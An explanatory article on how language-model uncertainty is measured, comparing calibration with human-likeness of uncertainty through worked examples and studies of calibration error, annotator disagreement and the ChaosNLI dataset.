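# Calibration versus human-likeness of uncertainty in language models

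## How is uncertainty measured in language models and in people?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. Their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. To judge how far to rely on an answer, users need the model's confidence, a number or phrase indicating how likely the answer is to be right, or its opposite, the model's uncertainty.

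There are two standards for judging a model's uncertainty. It is calibrated if the model's confidence matches how often the model is right. It is human-like if the model is unsure on the questions where people are unsure, a property that some papers call "uncertainty alignment". Testing calibration requires a measure of the model's uncertainty and a list of correct answers. Testing human-likeness requires measures of both the model's uncertainty and people's uncertainty, and people's uncertainty is harder to measure.

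### Reading a model's uncertainty

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate routine then picks one. Suppose the model receives a question with four options, labeled A to D, and the text ends with "Answer:". It might give A a probability of 0.7 as the next token, and B, C and D 0.1 each.

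The simplest measure is the top probability. Here it is 0.7, which makes the uncertainty 0.3. Entropy takes in the other options too, and measures how evenly the probability is spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The option at 0.7 adds 0.36 to the sum and each of the three options at 0.1 adds 0.33, for a total of 1.36 bits. Four options at 0.25 each would give the maximum of 2 bits, so the model's uncertainty is 1.36/2 = 0.68 on a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all four options equally likely).

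The two measures can rank the same pair of questions in opposite ways. Suppose the model's probabilities on a second question are 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. The model is less sure than on the first question by top probability, but surer by entropy, which is 0.97 bits, because two options have zero probability. Brom (2026) proves in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that neither measure can be converted into the other when there are three or more options. A finding about "uncertainty" can therefore depend on which measure the researcher used.

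A real vocabulary also holds a lot besides four letters, and some of the probability goes to tokens like "The" or a line break. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, therefore use several narrower measures:

- Top-k entropy is the entropy of the k most probable tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one.
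- Choice entropy is the entropy of the answer labels alone (A to D here), rescaled in the same way.
- Nucleus size is the number of tokens in the smallest set whose probabilities add up to some threshold, say 0.95; in the example it is four.

All of these methods need the token probabilities. Anyone can read them from an open-weight model, meaning one that its developer has released for download. Developers of most closed models withhold them, so Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) could not extend the tests in *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty* to those models. Two other methods do not need the probabilities.

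Researchers can also measure a model's confidence by repeated sampling. They ask it the same question a hundred times, and if 70 of the replies are A, they take 0.7 as its confidence in A. For a one-token answer, this fraction should converge on the token probability with more samples, because choosing the token is the only random step. Sampling takes a hundred runs, while reading the probability takes one. Longer replies can mean the same thing in different words, so researchers usually count agreement in meaning, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains.

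The other method is to ask the model, which can state a percentage or choose a phrase such as "fairly sure". This is easy to do, but the reply is itself generated text and may not match the model's underlying probabilities. For example, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed models an answer either as the model's own earlier reply or as something the user had written, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it appeared as the model's own, depending on how the question was asked.

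The evidence does not consistently favour token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects earlier comparisons, of which one favoured stated confidence, another favoured token probabilities for less common questions, and a third favoured agreement among samples. The paper then shows that the best measure can change with how the comparison is set up, even for the same answers.

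Models' hidden probabilities have also become slightly easier to obtain. In 2026 several companies began to offer "decision models", which take a question with a fixed list of options and return a probability for each. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026) got such probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna through a dedicated interface, but they had to ask GPT-6 Sol, an ordinary text-generating model from the same company, to write its probabilities down.

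### Calibration and discrimination

Take all the answers that a model gives at 80% confidence. If the model is calibrated, 80 in every hundred of them are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration describes groups of answers, so a user cannot use it to determine whether a particular answer given with 80% confidence is correct.

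No test contains enough answers at exactly 0.80, or exactly 0.81, to check the condition directly. Researchers instead sort the answers into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of answers, nₘ is the number in bin m, and accₘ and confₘ are that bin's accuracy and average confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its answers fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 answers with an average confidence of 0.9, and 48 are right, so the accuracy is 0.80 and the gap is 0.10. The second has 40 answers with an average confidence of 0.6, and 26 are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08, where zero would be perfect.

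If all 100 answers go into a single bin, average confidence is 0.78, accuracy is 0.74, and the ECE drops to 0.04. The model is the same, but its overconfidence on the first batch now partly cancels its underconfidence on the second. ECE therefore depends on the bins, and figures from studies that used different bins are only roughly comparable. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) uses a procedure that looks for the largest number of bins at which accuracy still rises from each bin to the next, so the researcher doesn't choose the number.

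Calibration also depends on the sort of question, so a claim that a model is calibrated applies only to the sort it was tested on. Jev 1.13, one of the decision models that Madrid-García and colleagues tested, had an ECE of only 0.010 on rheumatology exam questions in English. When it had to pick the diagnosis from a list for written descriptions of difficult cases, its confidence averaged 0.66, but it was right only half the time.

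A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right and assigns 70% confidence to every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence can't help anyone find the 30 errors because it is the same for right and wrong answers. The model lacks discrimination, the ability of its confidence to separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. AUROC is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for this model, which is no better than chance.

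A model can also be miscalibrated despite a perfect AUROC. If it gives 99% confidence to each of its right answers and 95% to each of its wrong ones, its AUROC is 1, but a user who believed the 95% figure would be badly misled.

Most models are only moderately good at giving their correct answers more confidence than their wrong ones, so withholding the less confident answers also removes many correct ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, which is about the average of the published values the paper reviews. To bring its errors down to 5% this way, the model would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

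The standard fix for poor calibration is temperature scaling. Engineers choose one number, the temperature T, that best fits the model's probabilities to a set of questions with known answers. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) describes the adjustment as raising every probability to the power 1/T and then rescaling them to sum to 1. For example, a T of 2 turns probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 into about 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. The order of the options never changes, so Guo and colleagues could cut the ECE of one image classifier from 16.5% to 1.3% without altering any of its answers.

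### Base and instruction-tuned models

Much of the research compares two versions of a language model. A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is the same model after further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation, and it is the version the public normally uses.

Instruction tuning tends to worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, and took confidence from the token probabilities. Instruction tuning made all six models more accurate but worse calibrated. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 0.06 for the base models to 0.22 for the instruction-tuned ones in their normal chat format.

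This seems to happen partly because different kinds of training reward different things. Training on text prediction uses a scoring rule under which the best strategy is to give each token its true probability. Some later training methods lack this property. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one Mistral model. The base version was fairly well calibrated, as was a version further trained to imitate example replies under the same kind of scoring rule. A version trained on pairs of preferred and rejected replies was poorly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds the cruder reason that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores at least as well as one that sometimes answers "I don't know".

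### Reading people's uncertainty

Researchers cannot observe a person's probabilities directly, so they infer uncertainty from people's choices, response times and self-reports.

The spread of a group's answers is the easiest measure to obtain. Researchers ask many people the same question, record the share who choose each option (the human judgement distribution) and compute the entropy of those shares with the same formula as before. If 70% of respondents choose A and 10% choose each of the other three options, the group scores 0.68, the same as the model in the earlier example. Opinion polls supply large amounts of this data. The 38 survey questions that Moore, Watson and colleagues used each had more than 5,000 respondents.

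Response time reflects individual uncertainty more closely. Cognitive scientists have long treated slow choices as a sign of uncertainty, and Moore, Roberts and colleagues likewise measure individual uncertainty by the average time people take to answer a general-knowledge question. This measure is rough because longer questions take longer to read, however certain the reader is, and an average over many people still hides who hesitated.

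The most direct way to measure people's uncertainty is to ask how confident they are, but their answers, like a model's, may be unreliable. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) notes that people are generally not good at assessing their own uncertainty. Its annotation tool instead has people mark a range on a scale, and treats a wider range as more doubt. When people weren't asked how confident they were, researchers can try to infer it from their tone. For *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), annotators read online comments on moral disputes and rated how certain each commenter sounded, from 1 to 4. The annotators agreed with each other reasonably well but far from perfectly (0.69, where 1 is full agreement).

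These measures are not interchangeable. In particular, people in a group can disagree without being individually unsure. For example, three groups of 100 people might answer the question "Is it rude to recline your seat on a plane?"

| Group | Votes (yes/no) | Entropy of the votes | Each person's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two camps, each certain | 50/50 | 1 bit (the maximum) | 100% |
| Everyone torn, everyone guesses | about 50/50 | about 1 bit | 50% |
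| Everyone leans slightly to yes | 100/0 | 0 | 60% |

The votes in the first two groups look the same, although everyone in the first is certain and everyone in the second is entirely unsure. Everyone in the third group is also unsure, but the entropy is zero because they all gave the same answer. Entropy therefore measures disagreement between people, which is separate from the doubt each person has. The study of moral disputes measured disagreement by the share of commenters on the less common side of a dispute, and doubt by how certain the commenters sounded.

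Most comparisons of models with people still rely on group disagreement because, as Moore, Roberts and Watson explain, one person's uncertainty is hard to measure reliably. This approach assumes that a crowd's uncertainty is comparable to a single model's, which Moore, Watson and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. In the reclining seat example, a model that gives yes and no a probability of 0.5 each would match the first group perfectly but would not resemble any individual in it.

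## How can uncertainty be accurate but unlike ours, or like ours but inaccurate?

A model's uncertainty can be calibrated without being human-like, or human-like without being calibrated, because calibration depends on the model's own record of right and wrong answers, while human-likeness depends on people's uncertainty about the same questions. Moore, Watson and colleagues could measure human-likeness even on opinion questions, which have no correct answers.

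### Twenty questions

Suppose a quiz has twenty questions with two options each. On each of the first ten questions, 90% of people choose the right answer, and on each of the last ten, 60% do. The entropy of their votes is 0.47 bits per question on the first ten and 0.97 bits on the last ten, so people are much less sure about the last ten. For simplicity, assume each person is also 90% confident on the first ten and 60% confident on the last ten, which makes people perfectly calibrated.

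A model taking the same quiz shows the opposite pattern, getting six of the first ten questions right and nine of the second ten, perhaps because its training text covered the second topic better.

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.6 on each of the first ten questions and 0.9 on each of the second ten. It is calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it is least sure where people are surest. The usual measure of human-likeness is the correlation across questions between the model's uncertainty and people's, which is 1 if the two rise and fall together, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they run in opposite directions, as they do here.

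If the model instead copies people's confidence, with 0.9 on the first ten and 0.6 on the second, its confidence has a correlation of 1 with theirs. But it is 0.3 too high on the first ten and 0.3 too low on the second, for an ECE of 0.3. Its AUROC is 0.30, which is worse than chance. A user who double-checked only the less confident answers would find the one error in the second ten and miss the four in the first ten.

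The model could also give its overall accuracy, 0.75, every time. Any constant signal like this has an ECE of zero but no discrimination. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that calibration on a whole set of questions doesn't guarantee calibration on its parts. In the quiz, the constant 0.75 is too high by 0.15 on the first ten questions and too low by 0.15 on the second ten.

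Finally, a second model could have the human pattern of success, getting nine of the first ten questions right and six of the second ten. For this model, confidence of 0.9 on the first ten and 0.6 on the second ten is both calibrated and human-like.

| Right answers (first ten, second ten) | Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Correlation with people's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 9 | 0.6, 0.9 | 0 | 0.70 | −1 |
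| 6, 9 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 6, 9 | 0.75 throughout | 0 | 0.50 | undefined |
| 9, 6 | 0.9, 0.6 | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |

Real models can come close to the constant signal. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) compared several measures of confidence in small open-weight models on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for agreement among repeated samples. But stated confidence did well mainly by staying near the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never went above 0.50 once calibrated. Resolution, the average squared difference between the accuracy in each bin and the overall accuracy, was twice as high for agreement among samples (0.064 against 0.032), so anyone choosing by ECE alone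 would have picked the less useful measure.

### When the two standards coincide

The second model meets both standards with one signal because it fails on the questions people fail on. More generally, let a be the model's chance of getting a particular question right. The most informative calibrated signal equals a on every question, so it correlates with people's confidence exactly as much as a does. If people's confidence follows their success, the two standards coincide to the extent that the model and people succeed and fail on the same questions. A vaguer calibrated signal, like the constant 0.75, averages a over many questions, so it may not correlate with people's confidence even when a does.

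People can be certain and wrong, or unsure and usually right, as Moore, Watson and colleagues point out. Imagine a trick question on which 90% of people choose the same wrong answer. The entropy of their votes is 0.47 bits, the same as if 90% had chosen the right one. A model that usually gives the same wrong answer would need high confidence to be human-like but low confidence to be calibrated. For its uncertainty to be both, the model has to fail where people are unsure, not just where they are wrong.

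In *The Shared Word*, van Noord and Voors (2026) gave 200 Dutch word puzzles to 27 model set-ups and had three people attempt each puzzle. The stronger models generally did better on puzzles that more of the people had solved, though the pattern was less regular among the smaller models. GPT-4.1 solved 31% of the puzzles that nobody had solved and 79% of those that all three people had solved. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% and 95%. A calibrated GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore still be least sure where people do worst, but its confidence would vary much less than that of a calibrated GPT-4.1.

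In *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025) also found a positive correlation between human and model error rates on almost 4,000 Japanese quiz questions. But in half of their set-ups, the models made the most errors on questions that only 20% to 40% of people got wrong. Part of the difference seems to come from the models' training data. GPT-4o got 97% right when the answer had its own Wikipedia article and 87% when it had no entry, while people scored about 41% either way. The comparison is a little uneven because the people were playing a buzzer game and could answer before seeing the whole question.

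Other tasks show a weaker connection. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) compared people's and models' accuracy on 18 analogy problems and found a statistically significant correlation for only one model, under one of its prompting methods. With so few problems, the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) looked at models that score short written answers and found that disagreement between human scorers did not reliably predict where the models would do badly. I expect the same model to be both calibrated and human-like on some tasks but not on others.

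### Errors of level and errors of order

Multiplying every confidence value by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the correlation with people unchanged. Suppose the second model, the one with the human pattern of success, gives 0.99 on the first ten questions and 0.96 on the second ten. The correlation is still 1, but the model is badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.225. Replacing each value c with 10c − 9 turns 0.99 into 0.9 and 0.96 into 0.6, which brings the ECE to zero and keeps the questions in the same order. The model's confidence was at the wrong level, which engineers can correct by fitting a formula to questions with known answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports this kind of error in several families of models, whose confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high ECE.

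No such repair exists for the first model when it copies people. Its confidence is in the wrong order, higher on the ten questions where it does worse. Let a formula turn its two values into x on the first ten and y on the second ten, with x still above y. With the two halves in separate bins, the ECE is

(|x − 0.6| + |y − 0.9|) / 2 ≥ 0.15 + (x − y) / 2

so it always stays above 0.15. Setting both values to 0.75 gets it to zero, but only by erasing the difference between the halves. The formula 1.5 − c also gets it to zero by swapping the two values, and the correlation with people then goes from 1 to −1. For this model, any calibrated signal that tells the two halves apart has to disagree with people about which half is doubtful.

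The formula also has to act on the confidence value itself. Temperature scaling instead acts on the probabilities of the options, and with three or more options it can change which of two questions the model is surer about. For example, if one question has probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 0.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the top probabilities to 0.47 and 0.55, so the model becomes surer about the second question. Recalibrating a model this way can therefore make its uncertainty more or less human-like as a side effect.

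Confidence that matches people's can rank questions correctly by difficulty but still be too high or too low for a model whose ability differs from theirs. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence on each Dutch puzzle equaled the share of people, out of three, who solved it. The model's accuracy was 72.5% on the puzzles that nobody solved, and 90%, 93% and 95% on those that one, two and three people solved, so its ECE would be about 0.37. For GPT-4.1, which solved about as many puzzles as the people did, the same calculation gives about 0.17. Rescaling the confidence could correct the calibration of both models, because their accuracy rises with the number of people who solved the puzzle. Without rescaling, the more a model outperforms people, the more this confidence would understate its accuracy.

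### Similar doubts, similar answers and equal calibration

A model can be as uncertain as people are while giving the highest probability to a different answer, because entropy depends on the sizes of the probabilities and not on which options they belong to. If 70% of people choose A and the rest split evenly among the other options, a model that gives D a probability of 0.7 and splits the rest evenly has the same entropy, even though its most likely answer is D.

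Moore, Roberts and Watson found something close to this with ten models and 2,998 opinion-poll questions. The models' top answer matched people's on 27% to 43% of the questions, where guessing would give about 27%, and their rankings of all the options matched people's about as well as random rankings would. Yet several entropy measures correlated with people's disagreement at 0.5 or higher in every model.

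Finding that a model is as well calibrated as people, or better, does not show whether it doubts the same things. In the quiz, people are perfectly calibrated, and so is the first model when its confidence is 0.6 and then 0.9, although it and people have exactly opposite doubts.

Such comparisons are also hard to do fairly. Moore, Roberts and colleagues used the entropy of people's votes on four-option general-knowledge questions to measure their confidence. They put people's average calibration error at 0.226 and concluded that models tend to be better calibrated than people. But the error for people is the average gap on single questions, whereas the models' ECE is calculated from bins, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. Entropy is also a poor measure of people's confidence. If 90% of people choose the right answer and the rest split evenly, one minus the normalised entropy is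 0.69, which leaves a gap of 0.21 even if everyone judged their own chances perfectly. Much of the 0.226 could therefore come from using entropy to measure confidence.

Two models can be as confident as each other when right, and as confident as each other when wrong, and still differ in calibration. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) analyses models that differ only in accuracy. For example, two models might both average 0.9 confidence on their right answers and 0.7 on their wrong ones. If the first is right 90% of the time, its average confidence is 0.88, close to its accuracy. If the second is right half the time, its average confidence is 0.80, which is 0.30 too high. A model that learned to sound exactly as sure as people do, both when they are right and when they are wrong, would still be miscalibrated if it were wrong more often than they are.

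### Three meanings of "alignment"

Researchers use "alignment" to mean several different relations between a model's uncertainty and people, and a result about one doesn't carry over to another. Moore and his co-authors use it to mean human-likeness, which they measure by correlation.

A stricter requirement is that the model match the human judgement distribution. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, write it as

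P(Y = k | X = x) = f(k; x), for every option k.

To match people's uncertainty, a model must give each option a probability equal to the share of people who would choose it. If 70% of people choose A, the model has to give A a probability of 0.7. A perfect match on every question also makes the model's entropy equal to people's, so the two entropies correlate perfectly as long as people's entropy varies across questions. But a perfect correlation between entropies doesn't guarantee that the probabilities match. This requirement makes most sense for questions without a single right answer, which have no answer key to calibrate against.

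A model that matches people perfectly may or may not be calibrated on questions with right answers, depending on how it picks its answers. In the quiz, such a model gives the right option a probability of 0.9 on each of the first ten questions and 0.6 on each of the second ten. If it always picks the more probable option, it gets all twenty right and is underconfident, with an ECE of 0.25. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, it gets about nine of the first ten and six of the second ten right, as people do, and its confidence is calibrated.

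Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, use "human-alignment" for a third property, joint monotonicity. Suppose a doctor and a model each have some confidence that a patient would benefit from a treatment. Call the doctor's confidence h and the model's b. In its exact form, the property requires that

P(Y = 1 | b′, h′) ≤ P(Y = 1 | b″, h″), whenever b′ ≤ b″ and h′ ≤ h″,

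where Y = 1 means that the patient would benefit. In other words, a benefit never becomes less likely when both confidences go up, or when one goes up and the other stays the same. The property fails if, among patients whom the doctor thinks unlikely to benefit, those with a model confidence of 0.8 benefit less often than those with 0.3. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibration alone does not rule this out.

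Joint monotonicity can hold whether or not the model's confidence resembles the doctor's. It holds if the benefit is more likely whenever either of them is more confident, even when their confidences are unrelated. It also holds if the model repeats the doctor's confidence, provided that this confidence rises with the chance of a benefit, but then the model gives the doctor no new information.

Some papers use "alignment" without comparing the model to people. *SAGE* (2026) trains a model to express doubt that matches the spread of its own sampled answers, and calls this "verbal uncertainty alignment". *Know When You're Wrong* uses "aligning" confidence with correctness to mean calibrating it.

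## What should a model's probabilities mean when people disagree?

Testing calibration requires a list of correct answers, but for many questions researchers make that list by taking a vote. In natural language inference, a standard example, people read two sentences and decide whether the first makes the second definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In one pair, the first sentence is "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the second is "The woman is sewing." Out of 100 people, 35 chose entailment, 34 contradiction and 31 neutral, so an answer key based on the most popular choice would mark entailment as correct by one vote.

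Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced the ChaosNLI dataset in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* They collected 100 votes on each of 4,645 items from three older datasets. From two of these, SNLI and MNLI, they took only items on which no more than three of the five people who originally labeled them had agreed. The new votes changed the majority answer on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. For example, three of the five original annotators thought that a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on was definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, meaning that she might or might not be. A model that answered neutral would be marked wrong under the original votes and right under the new ones, which would also change its measured calibration.

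### Two readings of the same probabilities

Suppose a model gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan and colleagues ask whether this means that all three are plausible or that the user shouldn't trust the prediction. On the loom question, these probabilities would describe people's votes very well, since the votes split almost exactly into thirds. But a model that couldn't make sense of the sentences at all might give the same probabilities. A user who knew that people were split could accept that the question has no agreed answer, but would look for a better source if they knew that the model hadn't understood the sentences.

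How to test a model's probabilities depends on what they are meant to express. If they express the chance that the model is wrong, the test is ordinary calibration, which researchers check over a whole group of questions. If they express variation among people, the test is whether the model matches the distribution of human judgements on each individual question.

Explanations of calibration are often unclear about which event a probability refers to. Baan and colleagues quote a typical one, which says that an event with a predicted probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time. The "event" could be the model being right or a person choosing a particular answer.

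They also point out that text classifiers trained in the usual way cannot represent doubt about their own correctness. They learn how likely each label is for a given text, which is closer to variation among people. But most datasets record only one label per text, so the training data doesn't show how people split on any particular text.

### A perfect predictor with poor calibration

In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan and colleagues (2022) argue that the standard test, expected calibration error (ECE), gives the wrong result when people disagree. They imagine an oracle that knows exactly how people vote on every question and reports those shares as its probabilities. Suppose people split 75/25 on every question. The oracle always names the majority answer, so it is 100% accurate against a majority-vote key, but its confidence is 75%, the majority's share. This gap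 gives an ECE of 0.25, even though no predictor could describe people better. To bring its ECE down to zero, the oracle would have to report 100% confidence on every question.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question on which people split 60/40. A model that names the majority answer with 100% confidence has no calibration error, but a user would not learn that 40% of people disagreed.

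The oracle's ECE is high because the oracle reports the probability of one event and the test scores it on another. If 75 of 100 people chose A, A is certainly the majority answer, so the right confidence for that claim is 100%. The oracle reports 75%, the chance that a randomly chosen one of them picked A. If researchers scored each answer against one randomly chosen person instead of the majority, the oracle's ECE would be zero, apart from sampling error. So the argument counts against majority-vote answer keys, not against calibration.

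Scoring against random people is still a weak test, though, because a constant signal can pass it, as in the twenty-question quiz. If people are unanimous on half the questions and split 50/50 on the other half, a predictor that always names a most popular answer with 75% confidence is perfectly calibrated but off by 25 points on every single question. To catch this, researchers have to compare the model with people question by question, and Baan and colleagues propose three measures for doing so:

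- Human entropy calibration error (EntCE) is the model's entropy minus the entropy of people's votes. It is negative if the model is surer than people are united.
- Human ranking calibration score (RankCS) is the share of questions on which the model ranks all the answers in the same order as people do.
- Human distribution calibration error (DistCE) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and people's shares. It is the fraction of the votes that would have to move to make the two match.

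Suppose people split 60/30/10 over answers A, B and C. A model that gives them 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 has an EntCE of zero, but it swaps A and B. A model that gives 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03 has the right order but puts far too much probability on A, with an EntCE of −0.74 bits. Both have a DistCE of 0.30, so DistCE alone doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes.

### The ChaosNLI experiment

Baan and colleagues tried these measures on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They trained RoBERTa further on SNLI and compared it with the oracle before and after temperature scaling. RoBERTa is a small language model from 2019, so the results are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what models can do.

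| | Oracle | RoBERTa | RoBERTa after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| ECE | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Average size of EntCE | 0 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| RankCS | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average DistCE | 0 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

The oracle has the worst ECE of the three, and the scaled RoBERTa's is almost perfect. But 22% of the scaled model's probability would still have to move to other answers to match people's votes. The test also favored temperature scaling, because Baan and colleagues chose the temperature using the test questions.

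After scaling, RoBERTa was about as confident on average as people were united, but on individual questions it often had the wrong level of confidence or put its confidence in the wrong answer. The oracle's ECE implies that the majority's average share was about 0.75. RoBERTa's average confidence after scaling must have been close to that, since it was within about 0.03 of the model's accuracy of 0.74. Scaling reduced the number of questions on which the model was very far from people, but also the number on which it matched them almost exactly.

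Baan and colleagues estimated how small the distance could realistically get by building two predictors, each from a random sample of 20 human votes per question. For a 75/25 split, a sample of that size misses the true share by seven or eight percentage points on average. The two predictors' errors had almost the same distribution, while RoBERTa's errors reached much larger values, even after scaling.

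Temperature scaling improved both measures here, but in newer work on emotions in online comments, it improved one and worsened the other. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) compared four ways of training a classifier on annotators' vote shares. The method whose probabilities were closest to those vote shares had the worst ECE, at 0.193, compared with 0.085 to 0.107 for the other three.

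### How well do current models predict disagreement?

Unlike RoBERTa, chatbots can respond to a direct question about how people would vote. Ni and colleagues asked models of 8 to 671 billion parameters what share of annotators would apply a label, using datasets on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. Even with the best setting for each dataset, predicted disagreement had only a weak to moderate correlation with real disagreement, from 0.18 to 0.46. A much smaller model that they trained on thousands of human vote shares did better on four of the five datasets, but its predictions had almost no correlation (0.02) with real disagreement on the fifth, which covered preferences between chatbot replies.

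Ni and colleagues were mainly interested in reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before answering. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning on problems such as maths and coding, where a program can check the answer. The study compared DeepSeek's R1 models with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. On comments where the minority made up at least a third of the votes, the reasoning model came closer to the human split in only 18% of the comparisons. On random samples, the results were mixed.

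Every kind of model did poorly on these contested comments, with average errors of 19 to 29 points across all datasets. The minority's share was always between a third and a half, so always predicting 50% would have given an error of at most 17 points. That strategy would be useless for finding contested comments, but the comparison shows how often the models predicted agreement that wasn't there.

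Reasoning itself may not be the cause, since ordinary chat models' predictions improved in 70% of the comparisons on the contested comments when they wrote out their thinking first. Ni and colleagues also read a sample of the replies. Those from reasoning models usually focused on the labeling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while those from chat models discussed people with different backgrounds. This fits the idea that training on problems with one checkable answer leads a model to treat other questions as having one answer, but they read only 40 examples.

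In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how far seven open-weight reasoning models' answer probabilities were from ChaosNLI's vote shares before and after reasoning. The distance fell in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, though usually not by much. Ni and colleagues instead compared models with different training, so the two results, which seem to conflict, can both be true if reasoning text helps a little and training on checkable answers does harm.

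Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that another model had written. On the MNLI items, the choice of reasoning explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from people's answers. Most of the variation in distance depended on which model was reading. The reasoning determined which answer the model ranked first, but had much less influence on how the model spread the remaining probability.

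Ni and colleagues tested models from early 2025 or before, but later tests haven't found that the problem has gone away. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), at least 25 people judged how likely each of 210 inferences was. Reasoning models' answers didn't match the distribution of people's judgements and varied less.

A panel of language models may represent human disagreement no better than a handful of people would. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, had 32 models vote on 1,000 items from each part of ChaosNLI and compared the models' vote shares with people's. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people's votes would have given an equally large error, and the result was between 2.3 and 3.8 people. A different panel of 32 models, judging whether online comments were toxic, matched only 1.5 people. Adding models would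 hardly help, because they tend to err in the same direction. By extrapolation, even an unlimited number of similar models would match no more than four people on ChaosNLI, far below the 20 human votes that Baan and colleagues used as a realistic target. Each model gave only one answer, however, so the models' own probabilities might do better than their votes.

### Where the argument stops

The oracle argument relies on the assumption that people's votes determine which answer is correct. This is reasonable for whether a joke is offensive, but not for questions of fact. Suppose 60 of 100 people say that the capital of Australia is Sydney and 40 say Canberra. A predictor that reproduced these shares would answer Sydney with 60% confidence, and its DistCE would be zero even though its answer was wrong. A model that is right about capitals 99% of the time should give Canberra a probability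 of 99%, regardless of how many people choose Sydney. Ordinary calibration is the right test for such questions because the correct answer doesn't depend on a vote.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, that human vote shares are the correct training target when annotators "legitimately disagree". This argument depends heavily on which disagreements count as legitimate. A split vote looks the same whether people read an ambiguous sentence differently, hold different values or don't know the answer, but only the first two are reasons to train a model to copy the split.

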